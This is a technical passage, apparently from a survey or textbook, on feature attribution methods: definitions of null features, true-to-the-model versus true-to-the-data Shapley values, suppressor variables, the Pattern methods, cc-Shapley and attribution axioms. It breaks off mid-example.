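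The risk-based and conditional verdicts agree if the loss rewards accurate probabilities and the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship, whether or not the feature is included. Suppose $X_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both $X_2$ and the target equal $X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ adds no information about the target once $X_1$ is known, but removing $X_2$ from a linear model raises its mean squared error from 0 to about 0.09.

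The marginal and causal definitions give the same result if the feature's value is assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. A glucose reading is not assigned at random, because the disease partly determines it.

If a feature is independent of the others and conditionally null, it is also marginally null. The reverse fails for the exclusive-or. A conditionally null feature can still be a cause. For example, a drug might prevent strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Once a model has the patient's blood pressure after treatment, whether the patient took the drug adds no information about stroke risk.

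### The same scores under different definitions

To see what happens when these conditions fail, Raskutti and colleagues generated ten kinds of artificial data. Each had 18 features, of which 12 were null (irrelevant) under every definition and 6 were related to each other or to the target in a known way. They measured the share of total importance that each method gave to null features, then repeated the measurement with the same importance scores but different definitions of null.

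In one dataset, every relevant feature had a near-copy that played no part in producing the target. Scoring features by their correlation with the target gave the near-copies high scores, which are correct under the marginal definition but wrong under the others. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial stand-in that has the same correlations, moved the near-copies' scores towards zero, more reliably with more data.

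In another dataset, the target was calculated from both features in each of three correlated pairs. Integrated Gradients gave credit to both features in each pair, which is correct under the functional definition but wrong under the conditional one. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without each feature in turn, gave almost no credit to any of the six features because each one's partner could replace it. Their scores were no larger than the random errors in the scores of the irrelevant features. A developer who deleted all the low-scoring features at once would have removed every feature the model needed.

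Methods that use different definitions also disagree on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours using 300 molecular measurements from 461 samples. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level, but knockoffs did not detect that it added any information to the other measurements. Knockoffs gave one microRNA a high score even though the average prediction barely changed with its level. But nobody knows the right answer for these data, and some of the methods used a second model, so differences in definition may not account for all the disagreement.

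A smaller case study shows the weakness of the pointwise definition. When a network classified images of a handwritten 0 with great confidence, the gradients were almost zero at every pixel, so hardly any pixel mattered by that definition. Integrated Gradients, which also uses gradients along the path from the baseline, still highlighted the digit.

### What a score of zero establishes

Even when a method targets the right definition, a zero score may not show that a feature is null. Raskutti and colleagues therefore separate the definition a method targets from the one its zero scores identify. We need to know whether every null feature scores zero and whether every feature that scores zero is null.

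Correlation is meant to measure importance under the marginal definition, but it passes only the first check. If $X$ follows a bell curve centred on zero and $Y = X^2$, the correlation is zero although $X$ completely determines $Y$. Mutual information passes both checks. LOCO passes both for the risk-based definition, provided that we know the exact risks instead of estimating them from a sample.

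Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature that the model ignores, but it can also give zero to a feature that the model uses, because positive and negative slopes can cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For $f(x) = x(1 - x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises and then falls back to its starting value, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it is the model's only feature.

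A risk-based version of Shapley values fails the first check. Suppose $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the target directly. Adding $X_1$ to a model that already has $X_3$ does not reduce its risk. But Shapley values average over all orders in which features can be added, and $X_1$ does reduce the risk when it is added before the other two. So $X_1$ gets a positive score even though it is null in the full model.

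Some of these guarantees are weaker than they look. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one feature varies. Raskutti and colleagues credit it with exact identification, but only because they define its null as a flat curve. For $f = x_1 x_2$, if the features are independent and $x_2$ averages zero, the curve for $x_1$ is flat even though the model uses $x_1$.

### True to the model or true to the data

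The copied feature is also at the centre of an older dispute about Shapley values. True-to-the-data scores use Lundberg and Lee's expected output given the known features. True-to-the-model scores instead draw the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})].$$

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the model $f = x_1$ when $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ and both are fair bits. At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the scores must add up to ½. The true-to-the-model scores are ½ for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. With the other version, if $X_2$ comes first, learning that $X_2 = 1$ reveals that $X_1 = 1$ and raises the expected output from ½ to 1. If $X_2$ comes second, it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore ¼,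 the same as $X_1$'s, even though the model doesn't use $X_2$.

Janzing and colleagues consider this credit a mistake. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the outside world. Anyone can feed the program $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, even if no real case looks like that, and see that only $X_1$ has an effect. An experiment on the program would break the correlation between features. Doing so requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world and no estimate of how the features depend on one another. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) introduces a method that can only be true to the data, because it has no access to the model. It also points out that scores which respect correlations inherit any errors in the estimated dependence.

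The best argument for true-to-the-data scores uses the same example, in which the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give identical outputs for every case that can occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that such models should get the same explanation, and true-to-the-data scores guarantee this. True-to-the-model scores also rely on the model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data, where it may behave erratically.

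This difference can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of people. Its true-to-the-model score for sex fell to zero, but the two networks' true-to-the-data scores were similar. An auditor who relied on the zero could have missed that the network still treated men and women much as before. However, an auditor can't tell from the true-to-the-data score whether a model uses sex itself or something correlated with it.

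Frye and colleagues also created data in which five of each outlier's 20 features broke the usual pattern. A model detected the outliers perfectly, but the true-to-the-model scores failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter to two-thirds of cases, depending on the noise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers judged the scores by how they had generated the data rather than by how the model worked.

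True-to-the-data scores can also mislead when the aim is to learn about the data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated a target that depended on only one of two correlated features, and Shapley values gave the other some credit. They propose that a feature should score zero if and only if it is conditionally null. But then both copies in the example above would score zero, and no feature would account for the output. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

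A third group thinks both versions leave out the causal relations between features. Suppose income affects savings, and a bank's model uses both. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that true-to-the-model scores miss income's effect through savings, while true-to-the-data scores credit savings with part of income's effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, in linear models, causal scores match the true-to-the-model scores if the features are correlated only because of a common cause. If the features influence each other in both directions, the causal scores match the true-to-the-data scores.

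The two original versions agree when features are independent, but otherwise the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of score. In a gene experiment by Chen and colleagues, the true-to-the-data scores better explained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. But true-to-the-model scores also found more of the right genes once the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights across the group. That took seconds, while part of the true-to-the-data calculation took six hours.

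### Matching the definition to the purpose

For debugging, the functional definitions are usually the right ones. A developer who wants to delete a feature without changing any output needs it to be globally null, and one investigating a single strange output needs a local definition. If the developer can retrain the model, the risk-based definition is more useful, because a feature that the old model used may be easy to replace. The developer should then remove features one at a time and test again after each, since removing one of two duplicate features makes the other indispensable.

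For discovery, the choice of definition depends on what the scientist hopes to find. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area, which overlap. The conditional definition discounts both measurements, which suits someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely but not someone looking for any useful predictor. In experiments that switch off genes, Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the overall effect on another gene's activity from the direct effect that remains when all other genes' activity is held fixed. They consider the direct effect closer to what a drug developer needs.

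For fairness, Raskutti and colleagues apply the definitions to a protected attribute $A$, such as sex, and mostly replace the target with the model's output $\hat{Y}$:

| Fairness criterion | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $I(A; \hat{Y}) = 0$ | The output carries no information about sex |
| Equalized odds | $I(A; \hat{Y} \mid Y) = 0$ | The same holds among people with the same actual outcome |
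| Individual fairness | $\partial f / \partial A = 0$ | Changing only the attribute slightly does not change the output |
| No proxies | $I(X_j; A \mid X_{-j}) = 0$ | Feature $j$ reveals nothing about sex that the other features don't |
| Counterfactual fairness | $P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a))$ is the same for all $a$ | Setting sex does not change the distribution of outputs |

The hiring model meets the individual criterion, since it ignores sex, but fails demographic parity if women score lower on average.

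The copy and exclusive-or examples expose gaps in two of the other criteria. If two features both reveal an applicant's sex, neither adds information about sex once the other is known, so the proxy test flags neither. For the exclusive-or, suppose a bank approves only men in the north and only women in the south, with equal numbers of each sex in both regions. Half of the men and half of the women get loans, so the bank satisfies demographic parity and the formula for counterfactual fairness, even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision if the bank had recorded the other sex.

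For interventions, the right definition depends on what someone wants to change. The rejected applicant's question about getting an interview is functional, while the question about becoming better at the job is causal, as is a doctor's question about which treatment to choose. But causal relevance is the wrong standard for checking a diagnosis, because good evidence of a disease is often one of its effects. Martin and Haufe note that do-Shapley, a method that scores features by the effect of setting them, gives no credit to any feature when the target causes the features. The glucose test would therefore get no credit, which is correct if someone hopes to cure diabetes by changing the reading but wrong if they want to know which measurement reveals the disease.

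## Features that help prediction but carry no information about the target

The breakfast in the glucose test is a suppressor variable. An accurate model has to use suppressors, so an attribution score of zero would hide part of what the model does. But a suppressor alone carries no information about the target, so a high score can easily mislead readers.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Suppose a healthy person's reading is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then indicates disease in a 40-year-old but is normal for an 80-year-old. A model needs age to distinguish these cases, although age alone carries no information about who is ill.

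A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, may reject a good model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, warn of both mistakes. They argue that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume that it is related to the target, so explanation methods should make that assumption true. This became the statistical association property (SAP). If $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, then

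$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

where $X_j \not\perp Y$ means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. In other words, every marginally null feature must score zero. (In practice, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero.) The reverse need not hold, because a model may ignore a feature that is associated with the target.

A confounder influences both the target and another feature, so unlike a suppressor, it is associated with the target. The source tag in the horse pictures was informative because it appeared mostly with horses. *Feature salience* (2026) describes another kind of watermark, which is equally common in every class but partly covers the object. A good model might detect this watermark in order to subtract it from the object. A heatmap could highlight either kind, and the developer could not tell from the heatmap which one the model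 had found.

### A classification example, step by step

Haufe and colleagues use an example with two features. The target $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of $Y$. Their variances are 0.8 and 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. $X_2$ is pure noise, but it carries information about the noise in $X_1$.

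A linear model can subtract some multiple $b$ of $X_2$ from $X_1$:

$$X_1 - bX_2 = Y + (H_1 - bH_2).$$

The best $b$ makes the remaining noise as small as possible. The covariance of $H_1$ and $H_2$ is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8} \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.506$, so the variance of the remaining noise is

$$0.8 - 2b(0.506) + 0.5b^2.$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.288 at $b = 0.506/0.5 \approx 1.01$. The best weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −1.01, so the useless-looking feature gets slightly more weight, in magnitude, than the informative one. No model, linear or not, can classify these data more accurately.

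The model predicts $Y = 1$ when its output is positive. If $Y$ is 1, the output follows a bell curve centred on 1, and the prediction is wrong only when the noise is below −1. Accuracy therefore depends on the variance of the noise.

| Model | Noise variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.288 | 97% |
| $X_1$ alone | 0.8 | 87% |
| Both features, with $X_2$ shuffled among the cases | 1.31 | 81% |
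| $X_2$ alone | – | 50% |

Shuffling $X_2$ harms prediction more than removing it, because the fixed model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in $X_1$. Many tests of explanations remove or scramble the features with the highest scores and check whether the model gets worse. Removing or shuffling $X_2$ makes this model worse, so an explanation that highlights $X_2$ does well on such a test.

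### When using a feature removes its influence

In a simpler example from Haufe and colleagues, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and $X_2$ is again independent of $Y$. The best model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, which recovers the target exactly. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $X_1 = -2$ and the output is $-2 + 3 = 1$.

If $X_2$ had been 5 in the real world, $X_1$ would have been −4 and the output would still have been 1. But if someone edits only the model's input, changing $X_2$ from 3 to 5 and leaving $X_1$ at −2, the output rises to 3. The model includes $X_2$ so that its output will not depend on $X_2$ across real cases. Haufe and colleagues argue that examples like this call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

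The same is true of the best model in the classification example. Subtracting $1.01X_2$ removes all the noise in $X_1$ that is related to $X_2$, so the output is statistically independent of $X_2$ even though the model gives $X_2$ a large weight.

### Which methods score the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give in the classification example, then checks whether each method gives $X_2$ a score of zero. This is possible because the distribution of the data and the best model are both known. The table applies this approach to $f = x_1 - 1.01x_2$ at the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is 0.99.

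| Method | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | 2 | −1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero | 2 | −1.01 |
| SHAP, respecting correlations | 1.17 | −0.18 |
| Increase in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Increase in squared error when the feature is shuffled | 3.02 | 1.02 |

(Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients mistakenly includes squared terms, but the suppressor's score is non-zero either way.) LIME also fails, because its scores for a linear model are approximately proportional to the weights. Partial dependence plots fail too, because the curve for $X_2$ has a slope of −1.01. The nearest counterfactual to $(2, 1)$ on the decision boundary is about $(1.51, 1.49)$, so it changes $X_2$ as much as $X_1$. Someone who followed it in the real world would put half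 their effort into changing a feature that has no effect on the target. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a neural network, to the methods that fail, because earlier research showed that it also reduces to the weights for linear models.

Keeping only the highest-scoring features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can score higher than an informative feature. If the informative feature has variance 1, the suppressor has variance 0.15, and their correlation is −0.8, the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's.

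#### Shapley values and the choice of value function

Even when SHAP respects correlations, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that carries no information about the target. With no features known, the expected output is 0, and learning $X_2$ alone leaves it at 0. If $X_1 = 2$ is already known, the expected output is 1.35, and learning that $X_2 = 1$ lowers it to 0.99, a change of −0.36. SHAP averages the two changes, 0 and −0.36, so $X_2$ gets a score of −0.18, which comes entirely from the case where $X_1$ is already known.

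Other value functions give other results. An early version of Shapley values divides $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains, among the features. With a model refitted for each subset of features, $R^2$ is 0.78 for both features, 0.56 for $X_1$ alone and 0 for $X_2$ alone. The suppressor, $X_2$, scores half of the 0.22 that it adds to $X_1$, or 0.11. A faster approximation uses only the full model and splits $R^2$ into each feature's weight times its correlation with the target. $X_2$ then scores exactly zero because it is uncorrelated with the target. However, Martin and Haufe point out that the zero holds only for this example and this approximation, so it doesn't show that Shapley values in general can satisfy the property.

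Some methods do give $X_2$ a score of zero. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), calculates the model's average output for each value of a feature and measures how much that average varies. The average is the same for every value of $X_2$, so the score is zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues attribute such successes to the use of the data's correlations, but the SHAP result shows that this is not enough. FIRM evaluates each feature alone, whereas SHAP also evaluates $X_2$ when $X_1$ is known, which is the only case in which $X_2$ is related to the target.

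#### A test with 64 pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already found similar failures in an experiment. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 64-pixel images. A pattern related to the class appeared on the left side, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. A model could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left.

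Wilming, Budding and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated the class-related pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods based on shuffling levelled off at around 0.6, even when the model was almost perfectly accurate. FIRM and the Pattern method, described in the last part of this section, came close to 1. Some methods gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contained only the distraction, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal. They don't claim these numbers apply elsewhere, because nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in real data.

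### Why simple models share the problem

The best model in the classification example is already as simple as a model with two features can be. Its weights correctly describe how it calculates the output, but reading them as evidence about the target is a mistake. Replacing complex models with ones that people can read directly, as some researchers recommend, would not prevent this mistake.

The weights alone don't show what role a feature plays. In the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, the second feature might cancel noise in the first, as above. But if the features were two tests for the same disease with independent errors, the same formula would add up two pieces of evidence. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no model, however simple, can be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of the data. They accept that a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of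 those features could still be a suppressor.

Additive models are more flexible than linear ones. They replace each weight with a curve and add the results:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\bigr) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where $g$ is a fixed transformation, such as from a probability to log-odds. People can plot each curve and see how the prediction changes with that feature. In the blood pressure example, the curve for age would slope downwards, because an older person with the same reading is less likely to be ill. A reader could easily conclude that ageing protects against the disease. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that such curves can mislead in the same way as linear weights.

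### Is it a mistake to score a suppressor?

A non-zero score for $X_2$ is right if the question is what the function uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines attribution as dividing a single prediction into contributions from the features. At the input $(2, 1)$, the contributions 2 and −1.01 add up to the output of 0.99, so a score of zero for $X_2$ would leave −1.01 unexplained. $X_2$ also matters under the conditional definition, because it adds information to $X_1$, and under the risk-based definition, because the model does worse without it. It is null only under the marginal and causal definitions.

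Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods try to identify the features a model uses, but they argue that this isn't what people need. They say the SAP is necessary for the main purposes of explanation, which are checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions.

This seems too strong for checking models. Suppose a hospital's software starts attaching the wrong ages to patient records. In the classification example, the equivalent error reduces accuracy from 97 to 81 per cent, which is worse than if the model had never used the feature. An engineer looking for such weaknesses needs to know that the model relies on $X_2$, and a method that satisfies the property would hide this reliance. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that finding influential features may be useful for debugging, but argue that nobody can interpret this influence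 without considering the data.

The argument is more convincing when people want to learn about the target. A biologist who tests a high-scoring feature as a possible disease marker will waste an experiment if the feature only corrects for noise in another measurement. The argument is also more convincing when people want to change the target, because changing $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$.

#### Necessary but not sufficient

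Even for these purposes, Haufe and colleagues describe the SAP as necessary but not sufficient. A method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it, and so does one that ignores the model and measures how strongly each feature is associated with the target. Satisfying the SAP is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. It also doesn't show that a high-scoring feature would be a good target for intervention, since the SAP allows a high score for the glucose reading too.

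Wilming, Budding and colleagues propose keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the target, which would remove $X_2$. But a developer might learn more from seeing the two results separately, because a feature that the model uses but that is not itself associated with the target may well be a suppressor.

#### Interactions

A feature that carries no information about the target on its own may also help prediction through an interaction with another feature. If the target is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, neither bit alone is informative, but a model needs both. Applied to each feature separately, the criterion requires both bits to score zero, so it counts the correct explanation as wrong.

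Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with images, where the information about the class may lie entirely in how pixels relate to one another, and left a better definition to future work. Martin and Haufe now state that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is $Y = X_1 \cdot X_2$, which is an exclusive-or in another form if the features are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The paper appears to use 0 and 1 instead, but then each feature alone carries information about the product. Their method, cc-Shapley, gives each feature a score of ½ at the input $(1, 1)$, which violates the property as originally defined.

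They instead prove a modified version, which requires a score of zero only if the feature has no open path to the target in a diagram of causes and effects. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association. It can't if two arrows on the path point into the same variable, as the arrows from breakfast and diabetes do at glucose. Both inputs of an exclusive-or cause the target, so they have open paths to it and may have non-zero scores. The two versions agree if every open path produces an observable association. This assumption is called faithfulness in causal inference (unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations), and the exclusive-or violates it.

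This version handles both cases sensibly, but it lacks one of the original's main advantages, which is that anyone with enough data can test whether a feature is associated with the target. Applying this version to an interaction requires knowing the causal diagram.

### Methods built to meet the criterion

#### Pattern

The Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014, replaces the weights of a linear model with the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

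$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, f(X))}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}.$$

In the classification example, the covariance of $X_2$ with the output is $0.506 - 1.01 \times 0.5 = 0$. The scores are $(1, 0)$, which equal the amounts of $Y$ that went into the two features. Pattern requires the covariances in the data but no causal diagram.

The result depends on the model being good, however. Suppose a poorly trained model ignores $X_2$ and outputs $f = x_1$. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ share noise, the covariance of $X_2$ with the output is now 0.506, and Pattern gives $X_2$ a positive score. This score misrepresents the model, which doesn't use $X_2$, and also violates the SAP. Using the covariance with the target instead of the output would give zero again, but the scores would no longer depend on the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye,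 Haufe and Hansen, 2025) rejects that option because it would explain the task rather than the model.

#### PatternGAM

PatternGAM, the method of Clark and colleagues, extends the idea to additive models. It takes the curve that the model has learned for a feature and rescales it according to how well that curve predicts by itself:

$$f_j^{\text{Pattern}}(x_j) = b_j f_j(x_j) + d_j.$$

In the blood pressure example, the curve for age predicts nothing by itself, so $b_j$ is zero and the downward-sloping curve becomes flat. The method needs training data but no causal diagram, and the paper includes ways to handle interactions between pairs of features.

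Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM significantly outperforms popular attribution methods and direct reading of the curves on XAI-TRIS, a collection of artificial images in which the class-related pixels are known. They also applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts death from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. They describe three kinds of feature whose roles differ from what the original curves suggest. Some are classical suppressors. Others carry some information about mortality, but the model uses them in the opposite direction. Features in the third group predict mortality on their own, but the model hardly uses them alongside the other features. These results can suggest which curves may be misleading, but the hospital data have no known correct explanation to check them against.

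#### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, from Gjølbye and colleagues, explains single outputs of any model. It starts with a local linear explanation such as LIME's, then uses training cases close to the input to calculate the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output. These covariances replace the original scores.

Gjølbye and colleagues test PatternLocal on an exclusive-or problem with added noise. The target depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. One observed feature is the first signal plus noise, another is the second signal minus the same noise, and a third is the noise alone. LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all give the third feature, a suppressor, substantial scores, while PatternLocal reduces its score almost to zero. PatternLocal still gives scores to the other two features, which are informative through their interaction. The literal property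 would not allow this, because each of the two is independent of the target when considered alone.

The proof that the third feature scores zero assumes that giving more weight to nearby cases leaves the covariances between features unchanged, which is true only if the neighbourhood is very wide. In a small neighbourhood, the weighting weakens the correlations that the method relies on, so the method removes only part of the suppressor's score. With a wider neighbourhood, the method removes more of that score but describes the model's behaviour near the input less accurately.

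On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods in most of the non-linear tests. When shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but simple edge-detection filters, which do not use the model at all, did as well or better because the shapes had sharp outlines. PatternLocal also did better than the alternatives on brain scans with artificial lesions. But Gjølbye and colleagues chose every method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't be done for real data, where the answers are unknown. In a further test on recordings of brain activity, they describe the explanations as physiologically plausible, which is weaker evidence than a match with known answers.

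PatternLocal needs enough representative training cases near the input, and features that mean roughly the same thing in each case. It works for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs, where the same pixel may show a face in one picture and a wall in another.

#### cc-Shapley

Unlike the Pattern methods, cc-Shapley requires explicit causal knowledge, which can help in cases like the glucose test. Among patients with a reading of 135, Martin and Haufe's equation gives a 66 per cent probability of diabetes after an average breakfast (a carbohydrate intake of 60). At an intake of 90, the probability is under 2 per cent, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

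cc-Shapley (short for "causal context") changes what it means for the other features to be known. Instead of observing their values, we imagine setting them:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)],$$

where $S$ is the set of other features. The method averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading to 135, the reading no longer reveals anything about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then tells us nothing about the disease, and its score is zero. It still contributes indirectly, because knowing what the patient ate makes the glucose reading more informative, and this benefit counts towards the score of glucose.

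Martin and Haufe simulated data in which a high body mass index (BMI) made diabetes more likely. Ordinary Shapley values mostly gave high BMI a negative score, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. They also used 3,000 random linear systems to test how accounting for a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was a common effect, like the glucose reading, observing it often changed the first feature's importance considerably, but setting its value made almost no difference. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley also stayed closer than ordinary Shapley values to the single-feature associations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the scores are right, because single-feature associations can miss interactions.

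The method needs a correct causal diagram with no hidden common causes. In the linear simulations, an algorithm could recover the diagram from the data because the noise did not follow a bell curve, but in general, getting the diagram right requires expert knowledge. The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, each one has 524,288 possible sets of other features, and the basic method fits two models for each set. The method is also hard to apply to images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

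The formula for cc-Shapley contains the target $Y$ but not the model's function $f$, so its scores describe how features relate to the target and can't show whether a particular model uses a feature. Martin and Haufe also examined a causal version of Shapley values that uses the model, and it again gave breakfast a misleading negative score. A hospital that wants to know both what indicates diabetes and which features its software uses will need two explanations.

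## What axioms for attribution scores do and do not guarantee

Developers often defend an attribution method with a proof that its scores obey certain axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. If they altered the highest-scoring pixels and the output fell, the reason might be that the network had never seen such unnatural pictures. Checking whether the scores fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects had a similar problem, because a high score outside the box could be correct. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, pixels on the leaf also scored highly, and the network may well have used the leaf.

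An axiom avoids the experiment. It states a property that all attributions should have, and a proof can settle whether a method has it.

### The axioms

These are the most common axioms, for an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a model $f$:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness (or efficiency) | The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Linearity | The scores for $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$ |
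| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Null player (or dummy) | A feature that never affects the output scores zero |
| Symmetry | Two features that play the same role in $f$, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores |

Completeness matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium. Sundararajan and Najmi justify linearity by arguing that attribution forces the model into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

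The sensitivity axiom rules out the gradient as an attribution score. Suppose $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the gradient is zero because the function is flat at 2. This is a fault if the score should explain the difference from the baseline. But zero is the right answer to whether a small change to the input would alter the output, so an axiom designed for one question can exclude the correct answer to another.

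### How the axioms lead to Shapley values

With two features, the value function has only four values: $v(\varnothing)$, $v(1)$, $v(2)$ and $v(12)$. Apart from the constant $v(\varnothing)$, we can write it as the sum of an amount $a$ that appears whenever feature 1 is present, an amount $b$ that appears whenever feature 2 is present, and an amount $c$ that appears only when both are:

$$a = v(1) - v(\varnothing), \quad b = v(2) - v(\varnothing), \quad c = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

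Linearity lets us score each amount separately. Feature 2 has no effect on $a$, so it scores zero there and completeness gives all of $a$ to feature 1. In the same way, feature 2 gets all of $b$. The two features play identical roles in $c$, so symmetry and completeness give each of them half. The score of feature 1 is therefore

$$\phi_1 = a + \frac{c}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2}\bigl[v(12) - v(2)\bigr],$$

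which is its average contribution over the two possible orders, or its Shapley value. With more features the argument is the same, and each interaction is divided equally among the features in it.

Lundberg and Lee reach Shapley values from slightly different axioms. The main new one is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates consistency or their version of completeness. However, their theorem applies only after someone has decided how to define the model's output when a feature is absent.

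Uniqueness also depends on considering only whether each feature is present or absent. Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms, but it also uses values between the baseline and the input, so its scores can differ from Shapley values. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$ and Shapley values give $(½, ½)$. At this input, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a small increase in $x_2$ does nothing, which fits the Integrated Gradients scores. But setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero, which fits the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

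### Choosing the value function

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms constrain the value function $v$, but people read them as guarantees about the model $f$. When $v$ reflects correlations in the data, a feature that the model never uses can still change $v$ and so receive credit without violating the null-player axiom for $v$. This happened with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' survey data.

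In their own example, they trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression. The model ignored seven of the ten available features. They then calculated Shapley values using the average output for patients who matched the explained patient on the known features, and the seven unused features got non-zero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical scores.

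The noise has this effect because it makes every measurement unique, so any one value identifies the patient. The first feature added therefore moves $v$ from the average output to this patient's output and gets all the credit. Averaging over every order gives each feature a tenth of the credit. These scores satisfy every axiom for $v$, yet contain no information about which features the model uses. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar values must be to count as a match.

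Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem about $f$ itself. Baseline Shapley gave all seven unused features a score of zero, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

### A counterexample with one feature

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and the null-player axiom determine every score when a model uses only one feature. Any method that satisfies both axioms gives that feature $f(x) - f(x')$ and the others zero.

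Take the function

$$f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$$

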